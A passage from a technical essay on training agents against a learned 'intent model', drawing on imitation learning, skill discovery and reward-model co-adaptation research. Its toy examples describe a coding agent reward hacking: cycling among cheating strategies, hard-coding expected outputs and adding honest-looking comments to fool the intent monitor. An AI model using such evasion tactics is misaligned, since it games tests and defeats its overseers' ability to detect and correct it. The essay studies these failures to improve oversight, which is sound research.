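| Always left | 0.69 | 0.22 | Infinite |
| 40% left, 40% right, 20% into the obstacle | Infinite | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful. KL from policy to expert is lower for the policy that always goes left, while JS is lower for the one that crashes a fifth of the time. Orsini and colleagues point out that JS is symmetric, so it penalizes missing an expert behavior as much as adding one the expert never shows.

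All three measures are zero when the policy matches the expert, so the choice of measure matters only if the policy cannot match the expert or training stops before it does. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where the policy cannot match the expert. In its simplest test, the expert picks two of three actions equally often, and the learner must either commit to one of those two or use a random mixture that includes the third. Minimizing KL from policy to expert led the learner to commit to a single expert action, while minimizing JS or KL from expert to policy led it to the mixture. Ke and colleagues argue that committing to one behavior is often good enough, and safer than combining two, which could mean hitting a tree by steering between the expert's left and right turns around it.

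This advantage may not carry over to human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues found that the KL reward worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, but GAIL's reward worked better in the two environments with human ones. They suspect that JS's upper limit of ln 2 helps when an exact match is impossible.

### Two measurements from image GANs

Two older studies of image GANs, from before diffusion models became dominant, tried to find out what happens inside training when modes disappear.

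*Spectral Regularization for Combating Mode Collapse in GANs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined the singular values of the discriminator's weight matrices, which measure how strongly a layer responds to different directions in its input. The researchers trained GANs in 26 settings with spectral normalization, which fixes each matrix's largest singular value at 1 but leaves the others free. In ten settings, many of the other values fell sharply, so the layers responded to few directions. Mode collapse occurred in the same ten settings. In one typical run, image quality was good until iteration 19,000. Quality and singular values both began to fall at 20,000 and had dropped sharply by 21,000.

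Raising the smaller singular values prevented mode collapse in all ten settings. It also prevented collapse when Liu and colleagues applied it to a run that was about to collapse. This suggests that the loss of directions was a cause, although the change also improved Inception Scores in the 16 settings that had never collapsed. Liu and colleagues identified collapse from quality scores and by looking at the images, not by counting missing modes.

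All ten collapses happened with discriminators of 64 channels or fewer. A probe that reads an agent's activations is often much smaller. A linear probe responds to only one direction, so an agent might avoid it by switching to a strategy that the direction doesn't capture.

Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, studied the role of randomness in training. They gave the generator a fixed set of 12,800 inputs, one for each training image, and varied the batch size. To measure dropped modes, they searched for the generated image most similar to each of 200 real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average pixel difference was 4.9 on a 255-point scale with batches of 3,200 and 29.5 with batches of 50. Adding noise to the inputs while keeping batches of 3,200 raised the difference to 32.2.

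With little randomness, the generator covered almost everything, but only by nearly copying the training set. Its images differed from their closest training images by just 4.9. Large batches alone don't reliably prevent collapse. In Liu and colleagues' narrower networks, where the generator's inputs were not fixed, large batches tended to make collapse more likely.

### Keeping behaviors apart with a latent intention

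Imitation researchers have also tried giving the policy a reason to keep several behaviors. Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, mixed demonstrations of different skills without labeling them. They added an input i to the policy, which they call a latent intention, and trained as follows:

1. The program draws a random value of i and gives it to the policy.
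2. The policy acts, and a discriminator compares its actions with the mixed demonstrations, as in GAIL.
3. Another network tries to guess i from the policy's situations and actions.
4. The policy's reward is the discriminator's reward plus λ_I·log p(i|s,a), where p(i|s,a) is the probability that this network gives to the correct value.

The extra term is highest when different values of i lead to recognizably different behavior, and the discriminator keeps each behavior close to something in the demonstrations. A simulated walker trained on running forward, running backward and jumping learned all three. Without the extra term, it only jumped, whatever the value of i. A humanoid trained with the term ran forward and balanced almost as well as the experts but ran backward less well, while one trained without it only balanced.

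On a reaching task with four targets, the policy reached all four when i had four possible values. It reached only two when i was continuous and the number of targets had to be learned during training. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a closely related method, InfoGAIL, as a remedy for GAIL's difficulty with mixed demonstrations.

Despite its name, the latent intention is a code that the training program assigns, not a goal that it infers. In another test by Hausman and colleagues, all the demonstrations reached a single target the same way, but two values of i produced different routes to it. An intent model trained like the guessing network could therefore distinguish an agent's behaviors perfectly without identifying the agent's goal.

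### A toy case with three ways to cheat

An intent penalty is meant to eliminate some behaviors, so collapse onto honest work would be a success. But the agent can also move from one unwanted strategy to another. The earlier toy model left this out because it had only one motive.

Suppose a coding agent has three ways to cheat, A, B and C, each with a reward of 1.0, while honest work has a reward of 0.8. The intent model subtracts 0.5 from the reward of any strategy it classifies as cheating. In each round, the agent adopts the strategy with the highest reward, breaking ties in the repeating order A, B, C, and the developer then refits the intent model with correct labels. The table compares an intent model fitted only to the latest round with one fitted to all rounds so far.

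| Round | Penalized, latest round only | Agent's choice | Penalized, all examples kept | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A | None | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | B |
| 3 | B | C | A, B | C |
| 4 | C | A | A, B, C | Honest |
| 5 | A | B | A, B, C | Honest |

When the model is trained on only the latest examples, the agent keeps cheating in every round indefinitely. It ends each round on a strategy that the model doesn't penalize, so the penalty in the training log falls to zero. When the model is trained on all the examples, every form of cheating gets a reward of 0.5 from the fourth round on, and honest work gets the highest reward.

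A longer but limited memory only delays the problem. If the intent model keeps examples from the last ten rounds, the agent works honestly for eight rounds, until the examples of A expire, and then cheats for three. Honest behavior provides no new examples of cheating, so when the penalty succeeds, the intent model gradually loses the data that the penalty depends on.

The intent model only has to detect cheating more than 40% of the time to make it earn less than honest work. If it detects cheating with probability p, cheating earns 1 − 0.5p on average, which is less than the 0.8 for honest work when p exceeds 0.4. If the model also penalizes honest work 10% of the time, p must exceed 0.5. The developer needs this level of detection for every strategy that would otherwise earn more than honest work, including those the agent hasn't tried yet. Examples of old strategies help the model detect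 new ones only as far as it generalizes, and a real agent may have many more than three strategies.

### Cycling or narrowing

If an intent model is refitted only to recent behavior, the agent should therefore move through a succession of unwanted strategies and eventually return to old ones. A developer could watch for this by running each new version of the model on saved examples of earlier cheating. The model should get worse at detecting an old strategy before the agent returns to it. Refitting the model on old examples as well as recent ones, as imitation researchers do with replay buffers, should prevent these returns.

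The opposite risk is that the penalty reduces harmless variety. An intent model with a large archive of cheating may flag honest work that resembles it. Suppose two honest styles are equally good and equally common at first, but the model mistakenly subtracts 0.05 from the reward for one of them. Under the maximum-entropy formula π ∝ π₀·exp(R/β), with β = 0.01, the penalized style falls from 50% of the agent's work to 0.7%.

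*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty of this kind leaves every action with some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that a fixed KL or JS penalty can still leave almost all the probability on one strategy if the reward gap is large relative to β. Both results are consistent with the example, since 0.7% is not zero, but the second is more relevant in practice. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty may not help either. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, both directions tend to favor concentrated behavior under common settings, such as weak regularization.

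Narrowing can also happen without an intent penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the usual objective of maximizing average reward, and finds that it happens even when several outcomes are about equally good. Huang, Xu and Li trained language models on problems with automatically checked answers. In two model families and under five training recipes, including ones with KL and JS penalties, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly. Tests with prompts showed that the models were losing access to distinct ways of solving a problem. Prompting for several methods during training and balancing progress between them kept training stable and improved results by up to 13.4 percentage points.

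A developer who keeps a full archive should therefore expect less cheating but also fewer kinds of honest solution, and the task score may not change at first. The developer could estimate how much of this narrowing the intent model caused by comparing the variety of honest solutions with that in a run without the penalty.

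## What happens when agents are rewarded for readable intent

In unsupervised skill discovery, researchers train an agent together with a model that infers its aim. The agent has no task. The training program assigns it one of several labels, and the model, called a discriminator, tries to infer the label from the agent's behavior. The agent gets more reward when the discriminator is right, so it learns a set of distinguishable behaviors, or skills. Because the two networks share an objective, a conflict between them can't explain this method's failures.

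### The skill-inference reward

The standard version comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*. It resembles the latent-intention method of Hausman and colleagues without the demonstrations:

1. The program draws a label z at random, for instance a number from 1 to 10, and gives it to the policy for the whole episode.
2. The policy chooses each action based on the current situation s and the label.
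3. For each situation the agent reaches, the discriminator outputs q(z|s), its estimate of the probability of each label.
4. The policy earns log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability with which the program draws z.
5. The program trains the discriminator to give the true label a higher probability, and trains the policy to earn more reward.

With ten equally likely labels, p(z) is 0.1, and natural logarithms give these rewards:

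| Probability the discriminator gives the true label | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 (certain and right) | 2.30 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.01 (confidently wrong) | −2.30 |

The term −log p(z) does not depend on the policy, but it keeps the reward from being negative as long as the discriminator does at least as well as chance. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that without it, the best strategy would be to end the episode as soon as possible. An intent penalty applied at every step creates the same incentive.

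The method produced varied behavior on simulated robots. A two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forward and backward at several speeds and to do flips, without being rewarded for any of these. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that cooperation avoids many of the instabilities of adversarial training, and their results varied little across random seeds.

Cooperation does not guarantee stability, though. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) presented an earlier version in which joint training worked with linear models and few labels but failed with neural networks. They suspected that the reward was too noisy and changed too much while the policy was learning. Training succeeded when they held the reward fixed for a period while the policy learned, then held the policy fixed while the reward was learned. This is a refreshed scheme rather than a concurrent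 one. An intent penalty could therefore be unstable even for an agent that is not trying to hide its intent.

### Each network needs the other to be good first

At the start of training, the policy ignores its label, so it behaves the same under label 3 as under label 7. The discriminator can't learn to tell the labels apart and gives each one a probability of about 0.1. The reward is then near zero for every behavior, so it doesn't push the policy to act differently under different labels. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

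Training usually makes skills distinct by amplifying small accidental differences in the agent's early behavior. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) found that existing methods identified and reinforced different modes of behavior in a randomly initialized policy. These early accidents therefore strongly influence which skills the agent learns.

An intent model trained from scratch alongside an agent could have the same problem, since the agent's early behavior may reveal little about any goal. Labeled examples from other agents would help, because the model could then learn what an unwanted goal looks like before this agent shows one.

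### Unfamiliar situations earn less

Once the discriminator can recognize some skills, the reward favors situations already in its training data, a problem Gregor and colleagues described in 2016. An agent that reaches a new place may have found a good way to distinguish a skill, but the discriminator has no data from there and probably misidentifies the skill. The low reward discourages the agent from going back, so the discriminator never gets the data.

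Campos and colleagues show that better estimation alone won't solve this. Even if the discriminator estimates the probabilities perfectly from the agent's past behavior, an agent with N skills can earn up to log N in familiar situations but earns 0 in new ones. With ten skills, it can lose 2.30 in reward per step by leaving familiar situations. In their maze experiments, most skills stayed in the first room, and training did not expand the area that a random policy already reached.

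To keep the reward from changing with the policy, they first obtain a fixed set of situations that covers the environment, then fit a model that assigns labels to different regions, and only then train the policy against that frozen model. The resulting skills covered much more of the maze. But this method requires sampling the whole environment first, and no developer can collect in advance every strategy that a capable coding agent might invent. Limited exploration still motivates new methods, including *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025).

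The same pessimism can make an intent penalty suppress good behavior. In the earlier coding example, with a penalty weight of 2, familiar honest work succeeded half the time and had an unwantedness score of 0.1, so its average reward was 0.3. Suppose the agent tries a new honest method that works 90% of the time, but the intent model gives it a score of 0.5 because nothing like it was in the training data. The new method's average reward is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so training moves the agent back to the familiar method, which succeeds less often. With an accurate score of 0.1, the new method's average reward would have been 0.7.

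### DISDAIN

A discriminator can be unsure for two reasons. Two skills may really lead to the same situations, in which case the policy should change. Or the discriminator may lack data, in which case the agent should go back and supply more. The ordinary reward is equally low in both cases. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration*, separate them with a method called DISDAIN, which trains several discriminators from different random starting weights and adds a bonus where they disagree:

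bonus = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The table gives an example with two discriminators and two equally likely labels, A and B, where the true label is A. The skill reward uses the discriminators' average prediction.

| Case | First discriminator's probability for A | Second discriminator's probability for A | Skill reward | Bonus |
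|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, distinct skills | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Familiar, overlapping skills | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar situation | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.64 |

The last two rows have the same skill reward and differ only in the bonus. As the discriminators get more data from the unfamiliar situation, they come to agree and the bonus disappears. The method depends on the discriminators disagreeing where they lack data. If they all generalize in the same wrong way, the bonus is zero even in unfamiliar situations.

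Strouse and colleagues first tested DISDAIN in a grid world with four rooms and 104 positions. The agent started in a corner and had 20 steps, enough to reach all but one position, so it could learn at most 103 skills. The researchers measured the effective number of skills by exponentiating the average skill reward. Without a bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, they learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90. A simple bonus for rarely visited positions did about as well, but counting visits is impractical when an agent almost never encounters the same situation twice.

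The second test used 57 Atari video games, with 64 labels and 40 discriminators. The table shows in how many games each change did better than ordinary skill discovery. Random network distillation is a general-purpose bonus for novelty.

| Change | Games with more skills | Games with over 5 more skills |
|---|---|---|
| DISDAIN | 52 of 57 | 18 |
| Several discriminators, no bonus | 35 of 57 | 9 |
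| Random network distillation | 28 of 57 | 2 |

Averaging several discriminators therefore accounts for only part of the improvement. Strouse and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose bonus did poorly because it was designed for fixed rewards, whereas a skill-inference reward keeps changing.

On Atari, the discriminators' inputs came from the internal representation of a network that was still learning, so they drifted even when the agent's behavior didn't. Discriminators with hidden layers never converged under these conditions, but large groups of linear ones did. An ensemble of probes on a policy's changing activations could have the same problem with drifting inputs.

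DISDAIN's advantage seems to shrink in harder environments. In *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared it with their own method and with ordinary skill discovery. In four two-dimensional mazes, DISDAIN raised the skills' coverage of the maze by 9 to 17 percentage points. In three mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, it made almost no difference or did slightly worse. They think this happens because the first skills to reach a new area use up the bonus, leaving nothing to draw the others there.

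An intent penalty should not treat uncertainty as evidence of bad intent, but it should not copy DISDAIN's bonus either, because that would reward the agent for confusing the intent model. In skill discovery, the program samples the label itself, so every visit to an unfamiliar situation produces a correctly labeled example. An intent model gets no such label, so its uncertainty may persist, or the ensemble may agree on a wrong answer. Waiving the penalty whenever the models disagree would let unfamiliar ways of cheating go unpenalized. A developer could instead withhold the uncertain part of the penalty and have a person examine the trajectory to supply the missing label.

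### Trivial codes

An agent can also make its label easy to read without learning meaningfully different behavior, because the reward depends only on whether the discriminator can infer z. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) notes that even marginal differences in where skills end can maximize this kind of objective.

*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj et al., 2020) gives the example of a walking four-legged robot that lifts one foot either 9 or 10 centimeters at a particular moment. The difference hardly affects how it walks, but a precise discriminator can infer the skill label from it. For one of the paper's trained robots, every skill shown turns the robot clockwise, even though the reward included the skill-inference term.

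To fix this, they add random noise to the discriminator's input, so that the agent has to make its skills more distinct. Suppose the noise in the measured height has a standard deviation of 2 centimeters. The best possible guess about whether the true height is 9 or 10 centimeters is then right only about 60% of the time. If the two heights differ by 10 centimeters, the best guess is right about 99% of the time. But an agent can partly overcome the noise by repeating its code. If it holds the 1-centimeter difference for ten steps and the noise is independent at each step, accuracy rises to about 79%.

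Using noise also assumes that small differences are unimportant. In a computer program, changing one character can make a test pass for every input. Noise strong enough to hide trivial codes could hide that change too.

Another remedy is to limit what the discriminator can observe. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, trained a four-legged robot on 100 labels with four arrangements:

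| What the discriminator receives | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Body velocity and rotation | 42.9% |
| The same, plus the direction of gravity | 49.6% |
| All of these, plus joint positions and speeds | 22.2% |
| All of these, divided among three discriminators | 58.7% |

Reward rose fastest with the single discriminator that received all the information, but coverage was lowest. Most of the resulting skills consisted of standing still in different poses. With three discriminators, a stationary pose could satisfy the one that received joint data and, if the body was tilted, the one that received the direction of gravity. It could not satisfy the one that received velocity and rotation, so the robot also had to vary how it moved. The coverage measure includes velocity, rotation and the direction of gravity but not joint positions, so varying the joint positions alone does not raise it. Even so,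 Cui and colleagues clearly wanted a walking robot to learn more than a set of stationary poses.

Changing the reward can introduce a different bias. Some newer methods reward skills for moving far apart under a chosen distance measure, so trivial codes earn less reward. But *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) notes that this favors skills that move as fast as possible, even when speed isn't useful.

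Demonstrations are another way to restrict the available codes. In *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions*, Li, Blaes and colleagues (2022) trained one robot policy with two discriminators. An adversarial discriminator compared the robot's motion with unlabeled recordings, and a cooperative one inferred which label the policy had been given. With six labels and six kinds of recorded motion, each label came to stand for a different motion. Without the cooperative discriminator's reward, the robot made the same motion whatever the label. When the number of labels didn't match the number of motions, some labels came to stand for blends of several motions, so a readable label need not match any category that people would recognize.

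*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also applied the idea to language models. It put a numbered strategy label in the prompt and rewarded answers that were much more probable under that label than on average across labels, using the language model's own probabilities instead of a separate discriminator. On grade-school math problems, the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct rose by about 3% on average for two models but fell for a third. Shah and colleagues prove a link between readable labels and this success rate, but they assume that any label that changes the distribution of answers also changes the chance of success. This assumption excludes trivial codes, such as opening answers with a different phrase for each label.

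Second, an intent model can be highly accurate without inferring the aim that matters. A skill discriminator, which can be checked against the true label on every episode, can be right nearly every time even if all the skills amount to turning clockwise. An intent model could likewise distinguish two coding styles perfectly without detecting whether the agent means to solve the problem or game the tests. The feature-by-feature test that Sohm and colleagues used could reveal this problem.

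### When the agent gains by being misread

Skill discovery is only partly comparable to training with an intent penalty. In skill discovery, an agent always gains when the discriminator identifies its skill correctly, but under an intent penalty, an agent gains from being identified correctly only if its goals are acceptable. An agent with an unwanted goal gains when the model gets that goal wrong, so the small features that reveal an agent's true skill in skill discovery could instead indicate a false goal.

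Suppose an intent model has learned that honest programs usually contain comments explaining the method. An agent could add such comments to a program that hard-codes the expected outputs and, like the undetected cheat in the original coding example, earn more reward than it would for honest work. The model would still be just as accurate on older labeled examples, and the developer would have no record of the agent's true goal to check the new inferences against.

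Pessimism toward unfamiliar behavior arises whenever a model trained on past behavior gives low rewards to behavior outside its training data. It doesn't depend on cooperation, so the prediction should carry over fairly directly to intent penalties. The prediction about disguises is less certain. Skill discovery shows that reinforcement learning can find tiny features that a learned model responds to, but its reward never favors using them to mislead.

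## When a learned reward works only for the agent it grew up with

An agent and a reward model that train together can adjust to each other until the reward works only for that agent, which is called co-adaptation. Developers can miss this because they usually judge a learned reward by how well the agent trained on it behaves. A co-adapted intent model could give sensible penalties throughout a training run without having learned what makes a goal unwanted.

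In the extreme case of GAIL, the learned reward is the same everywhere once the policy matches the expert, so a new policy trained on it would learn nothing.

### The relearning test

A researcher can detect co-adaptation by freezing the learned reward, training a new policy on it from scratch, and measuring how well that policy does at the real task. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues call the new agent a relearner in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They argue that a method whose rewards fail this test has learned a policy, not a reward function. That may be fine for someone who wants only the trained agent, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to reuse an intent model on the next agent or who treats its output as evidence about goals.

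McKinney and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons between short clips of behavior. In each round of this refreshed scheme, the agent acts, a labeler picks the better of two clips, the training program fits the reward model to all comparisons so far, and the agent trains on the updated reward. The labeler was a program that knew the true reward and usually preferred the clip with more of it, so they could score every agent exactly.

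The main experiment used the simulated half-cheetah, whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Every run had 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, but the original agent's total training varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. Each training amount had ten learned rewards, with five relearners trained on each, for a total of 50 relearners per setting.

More training improved the original agents but made the relearners worse. Choosing a setting based on the original agent's performance would therefore have selected the reward that worked worst for training new agents.

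McKinney and colleagues suspect that the cause is the mix of clips used for comparisons. Each round supplied about 40 comparisons regardless of the training budget, but the original agent trained between rounds for an average of 20,000 steps on the smallest budget and 160,000 on the largest. An agent that improves a lot between rounds produces few clips of bad running. In the data they examined, the clips from the 8-million-step run were concentrated at high true reward, while those from the 1-million-step run covered the whole range. A reward model fitted mostly to good running may give poor guidance to a new agent, which starts out flailing. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by rebalancing the clips.

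### Why the original agent doesn't notice

A learned reward can be badly wrong about behavior that the original agent has given up and still have almost no effect on that agent. In the earlier coding example, cheating earns 1 before the penalty, honest work averages 0.5, and the penalty weight is 2. Suppose the intent model scores cheating at 0.8 and honest work at 0.1 until the agent cheats only once in 10,000 attempts. After many refits on almost entirely honest data, the score for cheating falls to 0.2. Cheating now earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 after the penalty, which is more than the 0.3 that honest work still earns.

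The reward favors cheating again, but the trained agent hardly ever cheats and so hardly ever collects it. If p is the probability of cheating, the policy gradient on the log-odds of cheating is

p(1 − p)·(0.6 − 0.3)

| Agent | p | Gradient toward cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| New agent | 0.5 | 0.075 |

The new agent moves toward cheating 2,500 times as fast. The original agent may stay honest for the rest of the run, but its honesty is left over from training against an earlier version of the intent model. A developer watching it would wrongly conclude that the penalty works.

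### Ensembles and empty rooms

A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows the mechanism in a 20-by-20 grid, split into two halves by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside half. The original agents mostly stayed there, so few comparisons came from the outside half. With little data to constrain the learned reward there, the network sometimes gave an outside cell more reward than any inside cell.

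With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the program instead averaged the normalized outputs of an ensemble of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its original agent. The original agents performed about the same either way, so their behavior would not have revealed that the single networks were faulty.

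An example with invented numbers shows why averaging can help so much. Suppose the best inside cell has a reward of 10, and each network's output for an unvisited outside cell is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. A single network then gives about 2.3% of outside cells a reward above 10, which is between four and five cells out of 200. The average of five independent networks has a standard deviation of 2.24, which reduces the expected number of such cells to less than 0.001. Real networks don't make independent errors, so the actual benefit will be smaller.

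Averaging several models might not help an intent penalty in the same way. It pulls the output for unfamiliar behavior toward whatever the networks typically output there. In the grid, that was safely below the reward for staying inside. In an intent model, it might be close to "no bad intent". If five intent models all give a new form of cheating a low score because none of them had training data on it, their average is also low, and the cheating goes almost unpunished.

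Training the original agent for longer doesn't always hurt relearners. On a smaller grid with a single rewarded corner, McKinney and colleagues found no significant drop in relearners' performance, although by a standard distance measure, the learned reward began to move away from the true one after 400,000 steps. They think that in such a simple environment the original agent either finds the best policy for the learned reward, as a relearner would, or fails completely. They caution that their fixes may not work on larger problems.

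### A reward that mostly passed

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repeated the test with a different kind of reward. Their method begins with a flawed reward that a person has written, and learns a correction g from comparisons:

repaired reward = written reward + g

In a traffic simulation, the written reward was the average speed of all cars, and self-driving cars maximized it by blocking an on-ramp so that slower traffic couldn't merge. In each round, a simulated labeler compares trajectories from the current agent with trajectories from a separate reference policy. The training loss keeps g near zero where the written reward ranks a pair correctly. Where the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favors lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising the reward of the better one.

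The researchers then trained new policies on the repaired rewards with different random seeds. These policies performed close to optimally in all three tasks: traffic control, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. When they kept training well past the number of steps used during the repair, performance held or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They recommend training a new policy for about as long as the policies used in the repair.

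That advice implies a mild form of co-adaptation, since the insulin reward is reliable only for agents trained about as much as the original. A developer who reused an intent model on a longer training run could have the same problem, even if the model had passed a relearning test of the usual length.

The reference policy probably contributed to the good results elsewhere, because it keeps adding behavior that the current agent would no longer produce. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one and concluded that coverage matters more than quality, which fits McKinney and colleagues' explanation. The written part of the reward may also have helped, because it never changes. The retraining test covered only repaired rewards, so it cannot separate these causes.

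### When a frozen reward is worse

The best evidence against freezing the reward model early, before it can co-adapt, comes from Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025). In *Cooper*, they trained small language models on math problems, using a reward model that estimated the probability that a response was correct, given the problem and the reference answer. They froze the reward model in one version and updated it after every policy update in the other, called Cooper.

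With the frozen reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the reward on training problems jumped to nearly 1.0. The policy had learned to produce incorrect responses that the reward model scored as correct. With Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy held. The table gives the average accuracy on five math tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
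|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.93% | 38.50% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.91% | 24.80% |
| Rule-based answer checker | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Cooper | 58.02% | 42.69% |

The frozen model made both policies much worse than no training at all, even though it was accurate by ordinary standards, scoring 89.4% on a benchmark of graded responses. The updated version stayed near 89.7% on the same benchmark throughout training. Despite this tiny difference, a policy could exploit the frozen model almost completely, while the updated one held up. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor predictor of how well a reward model will work when a policy is trained against it.

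Cooper took a response that the rule-based checker had accepted, had an assistant language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer, and trained the reward model to score the original higher. The labels therefore did not depend on the reward model's own scores. On the benchmark, 96% of the responses that the checker accepted were correct, although it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. Of the responses it rejected, 28% were correct, but Cooper used deliberately corrupted solutions as its wrong examples, and those are likely to be wrong. The checker also did nearly as well as Cooper when used alone as the reward. So a reliable source to learn from may matter more for a reward model than continued learning.

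### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep a reward model current without new labels. They start from the fact that a reward model of limited capacity can't be accurate everywhere. The best fit to responses from the initial policy generally isn't the best fit to responses from a later one, and more data from the initial policy doesn't fix this. Their remedy is importance weighting. At intervals, the program retrains the reward model on the original labeled pairs, but multiplies the loss for each pair of responses a and b by

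w = [π_now(a)·π_now(b)] / [π_old(a)·π_old(b)]

where π_old is the initial policy and π_now the current one. If the current policy is three times as likely to produce each response, the pair counts nine times as much.

In the main experiments, a larger reward model, instead of human judges, compared each policy's output with reference responses. The win rate for a billion-parameter model that summarized posts rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with two rounds of reweighting. On a chatbot task, it rose less, from 21.3% to 24.5%.

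Only part of this gain came from the weights. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the penalty for straying from a reference model, so that after each retraining it measured distance from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a single-seed comparison, standard training reached 59.6%, the new reference alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain was possible with the old reward model. Because raw weights vary wildly for whole texts, the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. This turns a weight of 1,000 into about 1.007, so the reweighting in these experiments must have been gentle.

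They also found that retraining after every 100,000 samples worked better than retraining after every 50,000 or 25,000. This goes against the toy model of cycling, in which frequent refits with small policy updates were more stable. They suspect less frequent retraining helped because each retraining resets the network that estimates future reward, and its early estimates are poor.

For an intent model, the method can only give more weight to behavior that someone has already labeled. If the original agent would have used some form of cheating once in a million attempts, a set of 20,000 labeled responses would contain 0.02 examples of it on average, so there would probably be no example to give more weight to.

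### The dilemma for an intent model

A frozen intent model becomes less accurate as the agent moves away from the behavior the model was fitted to. A model trained alongside the agent can stay accurate for the current agent but stop giving meaningful output for any other. Importance weighting makes this tradeoff explicit because it shifts weight toward the current agent's behavior and away from behavior that a new agent might start with.

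But the math policy that exploited a frozen reward and the half-cheetah relearners both trained against a fixed reward in regions where it had too little data. The math policy moved into those regions during training, while the relearners started there. The harm comes from forgetting, or never collecting, the data that a policy will need. Neither result shows that updating the reward is bad in itself.

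In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer the clearest evidence that a reward model trained alongside one agent can still train another. They alternately updated a Llama language model and its reward model. To update the reward model, they paired responses to the same prompt from before and after a policy update, discarded pairs where the current reward model scored the earlier response much higher, and labeled the later response as better in the rest. They then trained a different language model, Mistral-7B, with the resulting reward models and measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to a baseline's, correcting for length.

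| Reward model used to train Mistral-7B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 19.4% |
| Original | 42.0% |
| After one update | 45.5% |
| After two updates | 46.8% |

Updating the reward model alongside Llama made it better for training Mistral, the opposite of what happened with the half-cheetah. This may be because every update restarted from the original reward model and mixed the new comparisons with older ones that the original model had labeled. When Shi and colleagues used only the new comparisons, the reward model got slightly worse. When they used only the older ones, the policy's win rate fell by 6.3 points.

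The test was also gentle, because Mistral was already a capable assistant and went through only one round of training, so it had little chance to reach regions where the reward was wrong. The labeling rule would also be dangerous in an intent model. "Later is better" holds as long as training improves the agent, but if the agent has just learned to disguise its cheating, the rule labels the disguise as an improvement.

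### Shared shortcuts

In their April 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues warn more broadly about "co-adaptation". They use the word for any loop in which a policy and its evaluator keep adjusting to each other. They argue that without correction from outside the loop, both can settle on a shortcut that satisfies the evaluator but misses the point of the task. In their main example, a method called URPO, self-generated reward signals often failed to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data. Their evidence for a full collapse is thin, but it is easy to construct a theoretical example of the mechanism.

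Suppose an intent model labels its own training data. It calls any behavior with a score above 0.5 "cheating" and anything lower "honest", and each refit moves the score halfway to the label, which is 1 for cheating and 0 for honest. A disguised cheat then develops as follows:

| Starting score | After one refit | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

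A small difference in the first guess grows into near certainty in either direction, without any new information. In the second row, the agent learns that the disguise is safe, the intent model assigns a higher probability to the agent being honest, and training stabilizes. Accuracy against the model's own labels is perfect throughout.

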